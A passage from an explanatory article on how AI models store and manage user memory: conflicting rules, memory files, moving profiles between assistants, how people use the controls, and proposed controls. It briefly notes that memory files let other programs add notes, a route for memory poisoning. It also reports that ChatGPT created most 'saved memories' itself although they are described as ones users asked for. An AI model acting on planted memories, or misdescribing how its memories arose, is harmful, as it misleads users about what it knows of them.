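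Models don't reliably resolve such conflicts by themselves. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes how an assistant can store a new rule for editing text alongside the old one and switch unpredictably between them. In another example, Grush described a simulated investment as just for fun. Almost six months later, when he asked about real investments, the assistant told him how much his imaginary stock had risen.

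Users can avoid such conflicts by getting an answer without memory, but this also removes information they want the assistant to use. If a user switches personalisation off to get a lively restaurant, the assistant can't use the note about gluten either. ChatGPT users have to choose an unpersonalised temporary chat before the conversation starts and can't change the choice afterwards. Gemini users can switch personalisation off during a chat, but Gemini can still use what they said earlier in that conversation. OpenAI may also use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the user's personalisation settings.

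The rule also helps only people who know what their profile contains, because others have no reason to say "lively".

### Memory in files

Some assistants keep memory in ordinary text files. The developer Manton Reece wrote in June 2026 that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the personal agent OpenClaw use many such files, "which makes it fairly transparent". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps small files about the user and each project. Maestro, a separate program, displays these files so the user can read, correct, add or delete them.

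Files come close to Kay's ideal, since the user can change a sentence without asking a model to rewrite it, copy the files, and keep old versions. But people who don't write software may never open them, and a correct note can still lead to a poor answer. Files also make it easier for other programs with write access to the folder to add notes, which is another route for memory poisoning.

Whether users can open memory files depends on who stores them. Anthropic offers developers a tool that lets Claude read and write memory files, but the files stay in the developer's application. The application's users can inspect them only if the developer provides a way.

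### Taking a profile to another assistant

A user who leaves an assistant loses more if it has stored more about them. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) acknowledged that starting again with a new assistant can feel daunting, and announced two import tools for Gemini on 26 March. The first gives the user a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers that the user can paste into Gemini. The second accepts a ZIP file of the user's whole chat history. Google did not initially offer the tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but later announced memory import for the UK in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

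Anthropic added an import tool for Claude in the same month, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. The tool provides a prompt instructing the old assistant to list every memory, keep the user's words where possible and confirm whether the list is complete. Claude then extracts what it considers the key information and stores it as separate memories. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that importing is experimental and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Users can export memories from Claude by copying them from its settings or asking Claude to write them out verbatim.

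A profile therefore passes through at least two models before it reaches the new assistant, and either may drop or reword something. The profile also loses the evidence behind its statements. If "prefers quiet restaurants" came from one remark about a user's mother, the old assistant may be able to link to that chat, but the new one will have only the sentence. Gaertner observes that the text in Google's demonstration described itself as "a durable synthesis", although no person wrote it. Once the user has pasted such text into Gemini, the old assistant's guess can look like something the user chose to say.

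Importing the whole chat history keeps the evidence but gives a second company far more private information. Neither method removes anything from the first company, so a user who wants to leave completely still has to delete the old profile everywhere it is stored.

The pasted summary has an advantage over automatic transfer because the user can read the whole text before the new assistant receives it. Anthropic says users can change the prompt to exclude sensitive information. Users could also delete wrong guesses from the summary and restore conditions it dropped, such as "when Mum is coming". This takes a few minutes, and people have more reason than usual to do it when they are moving to a new assistant.

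### Whether people use the controls

Many people don't know there is a profile to check. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews with 18 users. A substantial group of them thought an assistant remembers things only within one conversation, and some started a new chat to "reset" it. Others thought memory was part of the model's training data, and many said they didn't understand how it worked. A user who believes a new chat clears everything is unlikely to look for a page of stored memories.

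*Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues, who found that people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and that many had mistaken expectations about what happens when they delete data or opt out of model training. People also seem to give few instructions about memory. Dash and colleagues searched records of actual use by keyword and found that only 25 of 80 participants had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to change its memory, though the search may have missed some requests.

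People still care about control, but they want different kinds. In the interviews with users of AI companions in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to mark memories as outdated or wrong. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a participant suggested blocking some memories temporarily and reactivating them later, because people's feelings about the past change. Deletion would be a poor substitute, since the user couldn't undo it when ready to talk about the subject again.

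### What better controls would cost in attention

More controls can leave users worse off if managing them takes too much work. *What should AI forget?* (2026) therefore asks people to rate the mental effort of managing an assistant's memory from 1 to 9, and also asks whether they understand and trust it. Dash and colleagues' data can be used to estimate how often some proposed controls would need the user's attention.

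An assistant could show each note to the user and save it only if they agree. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends letting users review details before the system stores them. This might interrupt users less often than they would expect. In Dash and colleagues' study, participants with saved memories had about 32 each, and everyone had used ChatGPT on at least 90 days, so confirming each memory would have meant at most about one question every three days of use. People might still get into the habit of agreeing without reading.

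If the assistant asked before saving only memories about health, religion and the other specially protected categories, which made up 7% of the memories, each person would get about two questions. The assistant would have to recognise these subjects correctly, and would save everything else without asking. Claude already does something similar. Once users allow it to remember sensitive topics, it shows a notice each time it saves one. Attribution Shield would intervene earlier, before the user sends the message. One of the companion users wanted to confirm each use of a memory, which would be far more tiring because a single memory may be relevant to dozens of conversations.

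**Expiry dates.** These cost the user almost nothing if the assistant sets them. A note about a cough could expire after a month, while an allergy would stay until the user removed it. For preferences that change slowly, the assistant could estimate when to check again. If a preference has a 3% chance of changing each month, the chance that it still holds is

$$0.97^{t}$$

after $t$ months, or 83% after six months and 69% after a year. An assistant that wants to be at least 80% sure should check during the eighth month. The 3% is invented, and a real assistant would have to estimate a rate for each kind of preference. A mistake could be serious if it let an allergy expire, so an expired note should prompt a question instead of silently disappearing. Gemini already deletes chats after 18 months by default, but that limit depends on the age of the chat and not on how long the information is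 likely to stay true.

**Separate profiles.** Claude gives each project its own memory, and ChatGPT offers project-only memory. This can keep a client's details out of the user's holiday plans, but the user has to put each conversation in the right place and repeat any facts that matter everywhere, such as a gluten allergy. The companion study suggests letting users set finer rules. For example, a user could restrict a disclosure about a problem at work to conversations about that problem, while letting selected details of their schedule inform advice on sleep. Such rules would protect privacy better, but few people would want to set them for every fact. The assistant could propose the rules and let the user correct the ones that matter.

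**Labels for stated and inferred notes.** *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google is working on a "Remembered items" page for Gemini that would list only the text and images users had explicitly asked it to remember. Such a label requires no work from the user, but it has to be accurate. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but in Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had created most of them on its own.

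A useful label would distinguish "you asked me to remember this", "you said this" and "I inferred this", and would show the original remark with its date. Users could then concentrate on the inferences, which were a minority of the memories in Dash and colleagues' study. The other memories could still be out of date, but expiry dates would catch some of those without the user having to look.
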